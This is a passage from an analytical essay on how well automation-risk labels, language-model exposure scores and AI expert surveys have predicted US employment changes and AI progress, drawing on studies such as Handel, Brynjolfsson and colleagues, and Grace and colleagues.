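Frey and Osborne argued that robots and machine learning were a break with earlier computing. If so, the occupations these technologies threaten should have begun to decline faster. Handel looked for such a change in 27 occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had used as examples. Total employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 percent from 2008 to 2018, compared with 6.6 percent for all jobs. It had grown by 8.5 percent in the previous decade.

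Handel then split the list in two. Employment grew by 13.9 percent in the ten occupations that earlier computing had left largely untouched, such as truck drivers, fast food workers and translators. It grew by only 2.7 percent in the other 17, which office software, the internet or offshoring had already affected. So where jobs were growing slowly or disappearing, older technology was usually a plausible cause.

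Other writers chose these examples, but Frey and Osborne also labeled some of the same occupations. Employment grew by 13.7 percent for paralegals, whom they had labeled 1 (automatable), and by 8.5 percent for lawyers, whom they had labeled 0 (not automatable).

Handel also calculated that only 9 percent of US jobs in 1999 were in occupations that shrank by at least a quarter per decade over the next 19 years. An occupation shrinking by a quarter per decade loses about 44 percent of its jobs in 20 years. Handel treats Frey and Osborne's 47 percent as a forecast of the share of jobs that would be lost, which they never claimed. The calculation is still a useful check on reading the high-risk group as a list of jobs that will be gone in two decades.

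Frey and Osborne argued that the BLS's ten-year projections lag behind technology. If so, the projections should have been too optimistic for occupations with high scores. In *Will AI replace your job?* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, June 2025), Wynne and Derr compared past projection errors with the 2013 scores and found little sign of a relationship. Either computerization mattered less than Frey and Osborne expected, or the BLS forecasters had already allowed for it. Either way, the scores would not have improved the official forecast.

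Wynne and Derr also compared each occupation's growth in 2003–13 with its growth in 2013–23. The change in growth was unrelated to the score. This test can only detect acceleration, though. An occupation that lost a third of its jobs in each decade would show no change, even if machines caused the losses in both.

The Chicago Fed's *Rethinking Automation Risk* covers 2019 to 2024, which includes the pandemic and the first two years of ChatGPT. Kristen Broady and two colleagues sorted 70 occupations by their 2013 scores and averaged the changes.

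| 2013 risk group | Occupations | Change in employment | Change in average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% | +21% |
| Low | 16 | +8% | +22% |

The low-risk group did best, as the scores would suggest. But the averages count every occupation equally, regardless of size, and one of the 36 high-risk occupations is fashion and other models, whose number rose by 131 percent. Without them, the average change in employment for the high-risk group is about −6 percent, the same as for the moderate group, and its average rise in pay is about 23 percent. The 70 occupations also leave out most of the workforce, because they come from the two ends of a ranking by how well Microsoft's Copilot chatbot can help with the work.

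The Oxford group had hand-labeled seven of the 70 as 1, and five of those seven grew. Employment rose 27 percent for market research analysts and 28 percent for industrial truck operators, who mostly drive forklifts. It fell 47 percent for switchboard operators and 8 percent for dishwashers.

### Six occupations

Looking at single occupations makes it easier to see what a change in employment can show about a label. The 2013 and 2025 figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2014 and 2026), and the starting figure for accountants comes from its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. The other figures come from Handel's article, which includes the self-employed in its figures for cashiers and truck operators.

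| Occupation | 2013 label | Jobs at start | Jobs at end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | 1 | 1,085,150 (2011) | 1,449,500 (2025) | +34% |
| Cashiers | 1 | 3,550,000 (2008) | 3,600,900 (2019) | +1% |
| Data entry keyers | 1 | 520,220 (1999) | 174,930 (2018) | −66% |
| Industrial truck and tractor operators | 1 | 610,300 (2008) | 634,700 (2019) | +4% |
| Chief executives | 0 | 248,760 (2013) | 204,350 (2025) | −18% |
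| Transportation, storage and distribution managers | 0 | 102,610 (2013) | 221,180 (2025) | +116% |

Of the occupations labeled automatable in 2013, accounting is the hardest to reconcile with its label. Total US employment grew by 17 percent from 2013 to 2025, and accounting employment grew considerably faster over a slightly longer period. Firms clearly haven't automated the whole job, but employment growth doesn't show how much of the bookkeeping is now done by software, because accountants may have moved on to advising and checking.

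The number of cashiers barely changed while total employment grew by 8 percent. BLS expected cashier jobs to fall by 7.4 percent between 2019 and 2029 because of self-checkout, mobile payments and the merging of checkout work into sales jobs. Job losses from self-checkout would only partly support the "automatable" label, because customers do the scanning instead of cashiers.

The decline in data entry keyers fits the label, and machines probably caused it, but it was already under way before 2013. Handel traces it to the spread of personal computers from the early 1980s and the later growth of digital data capture. Of the 30 occupations that lost the most jobs between 1999 and 2018, eight had a label of 1 and none had a 0. The labelers were therefore good at recognizing jobs that computers had already been shrinking, an easier task than predicting which jobs will shrink next.

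By contrast, the automatable label was at least partly right about what machines could do in forklift driving, since robots that move goods around warehouses exist and work well. Employment of forklift drivers kept growing anyway, probably because of online shopping.

Employment fell for chief executives and doubled for transportation managers, the two occupations labeled 0. Automation probably didn't cause the drop in chief executives, so the drop isn't evidence against their label. The doubling of transportation managers doesn't confirm their label either, because demand for shipping grew and the figures may not be fully comparable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used a new estimation method and a revised classification of occupations from May 2021.

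### "Perhaps a decade or two"

Frey and Osborne defend their estimates by saying that they measured potential automation, not job losses, and allowed a decade or two for it, until 2033 at the latest. Coelli and Borland's five years cover at most half of that period.

This is a good answer to anyone who expected 47 percent of jobs to vanish. Coelli and Borland accept it, so they tested only whether the scores had any power to explain the actual changes in employment, not whether the scores matched them. They reasoned that technology affects employment, so a good measure of automation should pick up some of that effect.

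The defense is weaker against the comparison with routine tasks. Frey and Osborne had written that existing frameworks "seem inadequate" for technology that goes beyond routine work, and offered their scores as a better guide, but the scores were no better for 2013 to 2018. They also wrote that high-probability occupations would probably be replaced "relatively soon", which is a reason to test the scores before 2033.

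Waiting longer won't necessarily settle the question, because the technology has changed since 2013. If paralegal jobs fall sharply by 2033, language models will be the most likely cause. The label of 1 would then be right, but for a reason the Oxford group did not have in mind.

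## Do language-model exposure scores predict employment since 2022?

Since 2022, language-model exposure scores have predicted changes in US employment fairly well for workers in their early twenties, but much less well for the workforce as a whole. The number of workers in their early twenties has fallen in the occupations that GPT-4 rated most exposed and grown in other occupations. Economists disagree about whether AI caused the fall, because the exposed occupations also employ more graduates, allow more remote work, and went through a boom and a slump around the pandemic.

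### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. They tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into fifths by exposure. Their main exposure scores were GPT-4's beta scores from 2023, not the human ratings.

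Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread job losses from AI in these figures.

Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Had the exposed group kept pace, its employment would have been 1.10 times the 2022 level instead of 0.89 times, so the shortfall is

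$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19.$$

The same calculation gave 15 percent with data up to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The scores don't account for age because GPT-4 rated tasks. A 23-year-old customer service representative has the same score as a 50-year-old one. The ratings could predict which occupations would change, but researchers needed the payroll data to learn that the change would fall on young workers. One explanation is that AI more easily replaces knowledge from books and courses, which is most of what new graduates have, than knowledge gained on the job.

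Firms reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer of them. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found a similar pattern in national survey data for workers of all ages. They combined the 2023 scores with a measure of how often job adverts in an industry ask for AI skills. Since language models appeared, unemployed workers who rank high on both have had the largest drop in their chances of finding a job, while rates of job loss have changed little between groups.

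The result holds without GPT-4's ratings, although other employment estimates have changed when a different AI model did the rating. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other scores, including the 2018 suitability index, the 2021 index of Felten and colleagues, and one built from conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 10 to 13 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, depending on the score, and grew in the least exposed fifths.

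Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records to distinguish occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude from those where they work alongside it. Employment growth among young workers was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on the measure of handing over tasks. The measure of working alongside Claude had no clear relationship with young workers' employment and a small positive one with employment of workers over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider these age differences their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs, but they don't claim that AI caused the decline. The usage records in the main version date from early 2025, more than two years into the decline, so some firms may have handed tasks to Claude because they had already stopped hiring juniors.

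The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients. From 2022 to 2024, young employment in the most exposed fifth grew 13 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth at the ADP firms, but only 2 points less in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The gap is similar in both sources for professional, information and financial firms (23 and 21 points). The sources differ on education, health and government, where the Census survey shows the most exposed fifth growing much faster. The Census Bureau changed its population weights in 2024, which may account for some of the difference. The 19 percent figure describes a large sample of mostly larger firms rather than the whole country.

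### The effect of controlling for education

Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so anything that hurt young graduates after 2022 would look like an effect of exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by adding controls one at a time. The table gives employment growth for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

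| Control | Firms tracked since 2018 | Firms tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Remote work offered in job adverts | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 (4.0) | −17.1 (3.7) |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| Interest rates, degrees and remote work | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

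Education is the only control that changes the estimates much. It halves the estimate in the longer sample, leaving it barely significant, and cuts the estimate in the shorter sample by more than two thirds. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may affect jobs through education, since formal schooling teaches the kind of knowledge that language models reproduce best. Controlling for education would then remove part of the effect they want to measure. But if young graduates were struggling for some other reason, such as schooling lost to the pandemic, the lower estimate would be better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range.

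Some evidence suggests that education doesn't fully explain the link between exposure and employment. Among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, employment fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed.

### Decline before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues argue that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to worsen relative to other occupations too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that someone in a given occupation and state was claiming benefits. This chance is normally much lower for workers in exposed occupations than for others. The gap started to shrink in early 2022 and had disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. Unemployment risk in the most exposed occupations leveled off after ChatGPT's release, but it should have risen if AI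 were the cause.

Interest rates are a proposed alternative explanation, since the Federal Reserve began raising them eight months before ChatGPT's release. In a model without interest rates, exposure has a large and highly significant effect after the release. When the model allows exposed occupations to respond differently to the Federal Reserve's rate, the post-release terms are no longer significant and add almost nothing to its fit.

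Unemployment claims miss people who have never had a job, the group in which the payroll data show the problem, so Frank and colleagues also followed about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from the class of 2021 onward entered highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gap opened months before ChatGPT's release. After the release, graduates whose courses covered more of what language models can do found work faster than other graduates, which would be surprising if employers no longer wanted those skills.

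Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends differed before ChatGPT, but argue that the earlier decline was the end of a pandemic boom. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, rose about 13 points above its 2018–19 level by mid-2020 and has since dropped by about 30 points. It was roughly back to its 2018–19 level by November 2022 and is now about 17 points below it. A correction should have stopped at the old level, but the gap kept widening for more than three years, including a period when interest rates were falling.

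This is a good reply to the idea that the whole decline is a correction. It is a weaker reply to the interest-rate explanation, because the control for interest-rate sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. Frank and colleagues' evidence on graduates ends in December 2024, so it can't explain the widening since then. Their results do show that a study which treats November 2022 as the start of the AI era, without accounting for earlier trends, will attribute changes to AI that were already under way.

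### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, proposed remote work as a cause that could persist after the pandemic boom ended. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who work from home, so firms that went remote may prefer experienced people. The occupations best suited to remote work are mostly those exposed to AI. Across 683 occupations, the 2023 AI scores have a rank correlation of 0.77 with the share of job adverts offering remote or hybrid work.

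One study covered 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered alone, a two-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with a fall of 4 to 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. Remote-work exposure alone gave about the same figure. When both were included together, the remote-work estimate barely changed, while the AI estimate shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

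Lambert and Schindler also found that firms and regions that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than others with a similar mix of occupations. They could not run the same test for AI because they had no equally broad record of which firms had adopted it. The study measures the balance between junior and senior hires, so it doesn't address whether AI has reduced hiring overall.

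Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's remote-work measure to their own analysis (third row of the table above), and the estimate fell by less than 3 points. They then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share of new hires. They suggest that the disagreement comes from differences in the data. Lambert and Schindler infer hires from online profiles and seniority from job titles and work histories, whereas payroll records give each worker's age.

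The two explanations may also be connected. David Deming, an economist who writes the newsletter Forked Lightning, argues in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that remote work broke junior jobs into separate pieces that machines could read. If so, firms that went remote were the first able to use AI in place of juniors, and controlling for remote work would hide part of AI's effect.

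### Danish workers who use chatbots

Researchers can avoid exposure scores by asking workers whether they use AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025) linked surveys on chatbot use to Danish administrative records. It found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and its confidence intervals ruled out effects larger than 1 percent. Workers reported saving 3 percent of their time on average.

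The updated study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and followed the records through December 2024. It can now rule out effects above 2 percent, and the result also holds for early-career jobs and for workplaces that invested heavily in AI. But employers added new tasks, such as overseeing AI output, and some chatbot users moved to better-paid occupations.

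Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not answer the Danish study directly. They say in a footnote that comparing adopters with non-adopters is promising but has its own problems: firms choose whether to adopt, surveys measure adoption poorly, and firms may change their hiring in anticipation of AI. Their finding on pay agrees with the Danish one, since base pay at the ADP firms differs little by exposure.

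The remaining conflict comes partly from which workers are compared. All 11 Danish occupations are highly exposed. If employers across an exposed occupation hired fewer beginners whether or not they had adopted chatbots, comparing adopters with non-adopters would not show the decline. The Danish study's earlier end date explains less of the conflict, because the ADP gap was already large by 2024. Denmark may differ from the United States, but the Danish result is the best evidence against reading a high exposure score as a sign that AI is already cutting the pay or hours of the people who use it.

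### Ratings made after the outcomes

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, built an exposure index that changes as AI improves. They divided O\*NET's tasks into 99,157 subtasks and had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rate each one's exposure at four stages of AI: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models, and agents. The average occupation's score rose from 12 to 45 out of 100. They compared each occupation's rise in exposure with its change in employment from early 2023 to early 2026 in the Current Population Survey, the national survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate.

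Total employment did not change significantly in occupations whose exposure rose more, but the number of workers under 30 in them fell by about 8 percent for each standard deviation of the rise. Dominski and colleagues controlled for the education of each occupation's workforce. The drop was larger, at about 10 percent, among young people without a degree. Customer service representatives accounted for about a quarter of the estimate for workers under 30, while computer occupations, whose exposure rose the most, accounted for 2 percent. The index therefore correctly predicted that exposed occupations would lose young workers on average, but most of the loss was not in the occupations with the highest scores.

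The ratings date from 2026, after the outcomes they are supposed to predict, so the language model's training data may include reports of those outcomes. If it included many articles about call centers cutting staff, the model might rate a 2023 chatbot's ability to do customer service higher than it would have at the time. The score would then partly reflect the job losses, and its correlation with them wouldn't be evidence of foresight. Telling the model to consider only 2023 technology doesn't remove the influence of its later training data.

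Dominski and colleagues checked whether their result depended on hindsight by using two sets of scores from early 2023, GPT-4's ratings and the language-modeling index of Felten and colleagues. The estimated decline in young workers was about as large with these scores, at 10.3 and 9.2 log points respectively, compared with 8.2 for their own index. The result therefore doesn't require hindsight. Their index also didn't identify the decline any better than the older ones, although it was much more detailed and made with newer models.

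Researchers also make choices after seeing outcomes. The 8 percent figure depends on comparisons that end in 2026, while those ending in 2025 give 3 to 5 percent. An earlier version of the paper, which Lund and colleagues summarize, used five stages and data up to early 2025, and linked higher exposure to lower total employment and higher unemployment. The current version finds neither link for workers as a whole.

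### Combining several indices

Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested a dozen scores against US unemployment insurance records from 2010 to 2020, including Frey and Osborne's probabilities, the 2018 suitability index, Webb's patent measures and older measures of routine work. Most pairs of scores were only weakly related. The best single score, from *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, explained 10.7 percent of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations, states and months, while Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1 percent. A combination of scores might do better than any single one.

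Lund and colleagues reported that all the scores together explained 29.1 percent of the variation in the 2023 version of their paper and 29.8 percent in the version published in 2025. In the 2023 version, a model with workers' skills, education, state and season explained 57.9 percent, and adding the scores raised this to 76.2 percent.

These gains are large, but they are weaker evidence for the raters than they seem. Each score's weight was fitted to the unemployment data, so a score could improve the fit even if higher scores went with lower unemployment. The claims data also sort workers into only about 22 broad occupation groups. With a dozen scores and so few groups, a model can reproduce many of the differences between groups whether or not the scores measure exposure. Frank, Ahn and Moro tested the model on held-out records, but its training data would have included nearly all of the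 same groups in other months or states. The 2023 version's data end in 2020, so its result doesn't show whether a combined index would have predicted what happened after ChatGPT.

### What a proper test would need

A test of an index has to meet general conditions, such as fixing the scores and the time horizon in advance. For language-model scores, the harder problem is finding jobs that differ in exposure but in little else. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35 percent of its workers with a degree, and only two can be done from home. In Dominski and colleagues' index, three quarters of the variation in exposure is between broad groups such as office work and construction.

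A bigger sample of workers doesn't solve this. Lambert and Schindler had 243 million hires, but each score takes one value per occupation, so they were comparing a few hundred occupations. When two predictors overlap this much, small differences decide which one gets the credit. Let $s_A$ be the fall in junior hiring that goes with AI exposure when it is the only predictor, $s_W$ the same for remote work, and $r$ the correlation between the two predictors. If both are on the same scale and the model has no other controls, the AI estimate in a joint model is

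$$b_A = \frac{s_A - r\,s_W}{1 - r^2}.$$

If $r = 0.77$ and remote work and AI exposure each give 5 points alone, the joint model gives each 2.8 points. If AI exposure alone gives 4 points instead, the joint model gives it 0.4 and remote work 4.7. Random errors in the ratings lower $s_A$, which puts an index made of guesses at a disadvantage against a count of actual job adverts. Lambert and Schindler simulated such errors and concluded that they would have to be implausibly large to explain their result.

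Dominski and colleagues improved the comparison by comparing occupations only with others in the same broad group, such as one office job with another. The decline among young workers was then 9.7 log points, slightly larger than before but less precisely estimated. This is probably the strongest sign that the scores capture more than the difference between desk work and manual work. Remote work could still explain the decline, because it also varies within groups. When they controlled for both the level and the growth of remote work, the decline was 4.7 log points and only weakly significant.

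Comparing young workers with older ones in the same occupation rules out a general fall in demand for what the occupation produces, but it doesn't separate the effect of language models from the effects of remote work and lost schooling, which should also hurt beginners most.

A scorer would also need to know which employers use AI, for what, and since when. The University of Warwick's *Remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* calls for such detailed data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't link their payroll records to firms' AI use because the firms are anonymous, so they could only compare states. They found that employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell most in the states where people use Claude most, by about 19 percent.

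The most informative occupations would be those where AI exposure and remote work point in opposite directions. Bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists have fairly high AI scores but can't easily work from home, while lawyers and family therapists can work from home but have relatively low AI scores. Employment of beginners should lag among the tellers and clerks if AI is the cause, and among the lawyers and therapists if remote work is. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower employment growth for young workers in exposed jobs that can't be done remotely. But many of those jobs are clerical and routine, and computers were replacing clerical workers long before ChatGPT, so the test would also have to control for older measures of routine work.

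## Do surveys of AI experts show the same labeling problems?

Surveys that ask AI experts when machines will reach a given level of ability share two faults with the 2013 labels. The answers vary greatly with the unit the question asks about, such as tasks or occupations, and the experts misjudged which abilities would come first. They have also mostly expected progress later than it came.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

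*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest case. It reports a fall 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, 15 percent of those contacted, who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. The survey asked 1,714 respondents to predict when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and asked 774 when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both questions came with instructions to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

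The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. That is the wrong way round. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines do every task better and more cheaply, no occupation should be out of their reach. If $O$ is the year in which every occupation becomes automatable and $T$ the year for every task, then $O \le T$, and for any year $t$

$$P(O \le t) \ge P(T \le t).$$

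The raw answers break this rule by a wide margin. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the medians.

| Median answer | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10 percent chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50 percent chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they offer several possible explanations. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations had first estimated when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated and named a job that might be among the last to be automated, and thinking about a hard case may have led them to give later dates. Some respondents may have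 considered physical work only when they thought about occupations. Others may have taken "automated" to mean that firms had already automated the work, despite the instruction.

The assumption about science probably explains little, unless many researchers think a collapse of research is quite likely. The other explanations all concern what people picture when they read the word "occupation", which also caused trouble in 2013. The Oxford labelers readily judged whole occupations automatable, while the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave whole occupations much later dates than tasks. So judgments about whole occupations aren't reliably biased in one direction, and shifting every answer the same way can't correct them.

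The gap appeared in more than one wave of the survey. In the first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), respondents put the automation of all labor 122 years away and the automation of every task at 2061. In 2022, the dates were 2164 for all labor and 2060 for every task.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

Grace and colleagues also asked every question about timing in two forms. Half the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a settled view should give the same forecast either way. But for machines doing every task, the chance reached 50 percent in 17 years among respondents who named years and in 34 years among those who gave probabilities.

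The form of the question also affects forecasts for single occupations. In Adamczewski's breakdown, the median respondent asked about 2043 gave retail sales a 50 percent chance of being automatable by then. Among respondents asked instead to name the year when the chance would reach 50 percent, only about 15 percent chose a year after 2043. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally. This equal weighting is a convention, like the half credit for software-dependent tasks in the 2023 exposure index.

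Turning these answers into one date takes further choices. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three points and averaged the curves. The curve has two parameters, so it can't always pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. According to Adamczewski, such distortions hardly change the combined result, but the method of combining respondents does. Averaging the years themselves doesn't work. A few respondents gave enormous numbers, so the mean wait for a 50 percent chance of full automation is about 784,000 years.

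Adamczewski pools the task and occupation questions and takes the median forecast, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. The same set of answers has therefore produced 2047, 2073 and 2116, much as the same set of hand labels produced 47 percent and 9 percent. Adamczewski also found that others have reported 2047 far more widely than 2116.

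The general forecast doesn't seem to rest on the forecasts for specific tasks either. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the date by which AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. From 2016 to 2022, a period that included the arrival of large language models, the general date had moved by one year. A separate 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), had also put human-level machine intelligence at 2060. AI Impacts, which runs the main survey, has since published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

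### The same 70 occupations, labeled again

For his 2017 study, Walsh asked groups much larger than the Oxford one which of its 70 occupations were likely to be at risk of automation in the next two decades.

| Group | Raters | Average number at risk, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 |
| Readers of a news site | 473 | 36.5 |
| Oxford group, 2013 | Unknown | 37 |

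The Oxford group had labeled about as many occupations automatable as lay readers did, and more than the typical expert did. But the lay readers were not a neutral comparison, because they reached the survey through an article that described Frey and Osborne's study and was about a poker program that had just beaten top professionals.

The disagreement among the experts matters more. The AI experts' totals had a standard deviation of 10.8, so a fairly cautious expert marked about 20 of the 70 occupations and a fairly bold one about 42. The Oxford group had chosen these occupations because the answers seemed clear. The original labelers may have been more confident than a different group would have been.

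Respondents who expected human-level machines later also marked fewer occupations. The AI experts' median date for a 50% chance of such machines was 2061, and the readers' was 2039. This suggests that a rater's label for an occupation such as loan officer partly reflects a general sense of how fast AI is moving, regardless of what the rater knows about loans.

### Two repairs to the 2013 method

Michael Osborne, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, later worked with others on designs that addressed some of its faults. Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, had AI experts rate individual work tasks, so a reader could dispute the rating of a specific task. But the raters were still AI specialists judging other people's work. A model trained on such ratings learns the specialists' beliefs, including any mistake they share about a whole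 class of tasks.

Bakhshi, Downing and colleagues (2017), in *The Future of Skills*, kept the occupation as the unit and changed how the labels came about. They showed panels of experts a subset of occupations, let them state how uncertain they were, and had an algorithm choose which occupation to put to them next. An algorithm of this kind, known as active learning, usually seeks out the unclear cases that the 2013 labelers had avoided:

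1. Fit a model to the labels collected so far.
2. Find the occupation whose label would teach the model most, often the one it is least sure about.
3. Ask the panel about that occupation, add the answer and start again.

Occupations unlike any labeled one, to which the 2013 model could only give even odds, are natural ones to ask the experts about.

The panels also answered a different question, about employment in 2030. According to *The Future of Skills*, earlier automation studies tended to ignore globalization, aging populations, urbanization and the green economy, which the panels were to take into account. Big Change's *Future of Skills* reports that about a tenth of the workforce is in occupations likely to grow as a share of employment, and about a fifth is in occupations likely to shrink.

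These labels can be checked more fully than the 2013 labels because they specify a date and an outcome that statisticians measure. However, they no longer isolate what the technology can do. A panel could correctly predict that health care will grow, purely because the population is aging, and still be wrong about what machines can do in a hospital. The method also still used a model to extend the experts' labels to occupations they never discussed.

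### How the forecasts have scored

Some expert forecasts can now be checked against outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 people, some specialists and some "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting events, answered 172 questions. When the forecasts were scored, 38 questions had known answers. Four of those concerned AI. Three were about scores on standard tests, and the fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

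| What happened | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Four outcomes are a small sample, and they all moved together as language models improved. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation but didn't clearly beat that rule.

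The institute has since set up a continuing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) surveyed 339 experts, whose median forecast was a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. (These are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize.) In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one, though formal validation could take several years. A correct solution would be consistent with the 60 percent forecast, though it would have come 14 years before the deadline.

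The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a later wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR reported a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure.

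Wording also caused problems for the panel. After critics objected to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its account of a question that had asked panelists to predict what the panel itself would later conclude. Expecting 30 percent of colleagues to eventually favor a description of the world is not the same as giving that description a 30 percent chance of being true.

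The broadest assessment, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, a writer, was not a neutral scorer, because the result favors people who expected fast progress and Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility. But the misses are large and include Todd's own. Todd guessed that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most guesses, but models had reached 94 percent by September.

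The forecasters did better on GDP and employment. Most had expected AI to have no large effect on either by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, recruited mainly through an AI newsletter and its social media posts. They got the year's benchmarks mostly right, with a median forecast of 40 percent on FrontierMath against an actual 40.7, but underestimated the combined revenue of three AI companies by almost half ($16 billion against $30.4 billion). The group was far from typical, since half expected machines that could do every task by 2030. But people who expected such machines later predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected them sooner.

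### Which work comes first

Recent forecasters erred on the order of events as well as the speed, and in one case the error is the one Frey and Osborne made. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 specific tasks and defined a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to. Respondents gave 35 of them at least an even chance within ten years. These are the latest dates they gave:

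| Task | Years until an even chance, from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Wire a new house | 17 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | 27 |

By this ranking, AI would wire houses a decade before it settled a famous conjecture. In the next wave, in December 2024, the median date for settling one was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI announced its solution less than two years later, and if it holds up, the forecast was about 28 years too late. Frey and Osborne had counted originality as a barrier to automation, and ten years later AI researchers still treated it as the last barrier AI would overcome.

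### Do technologists overrate their own field?

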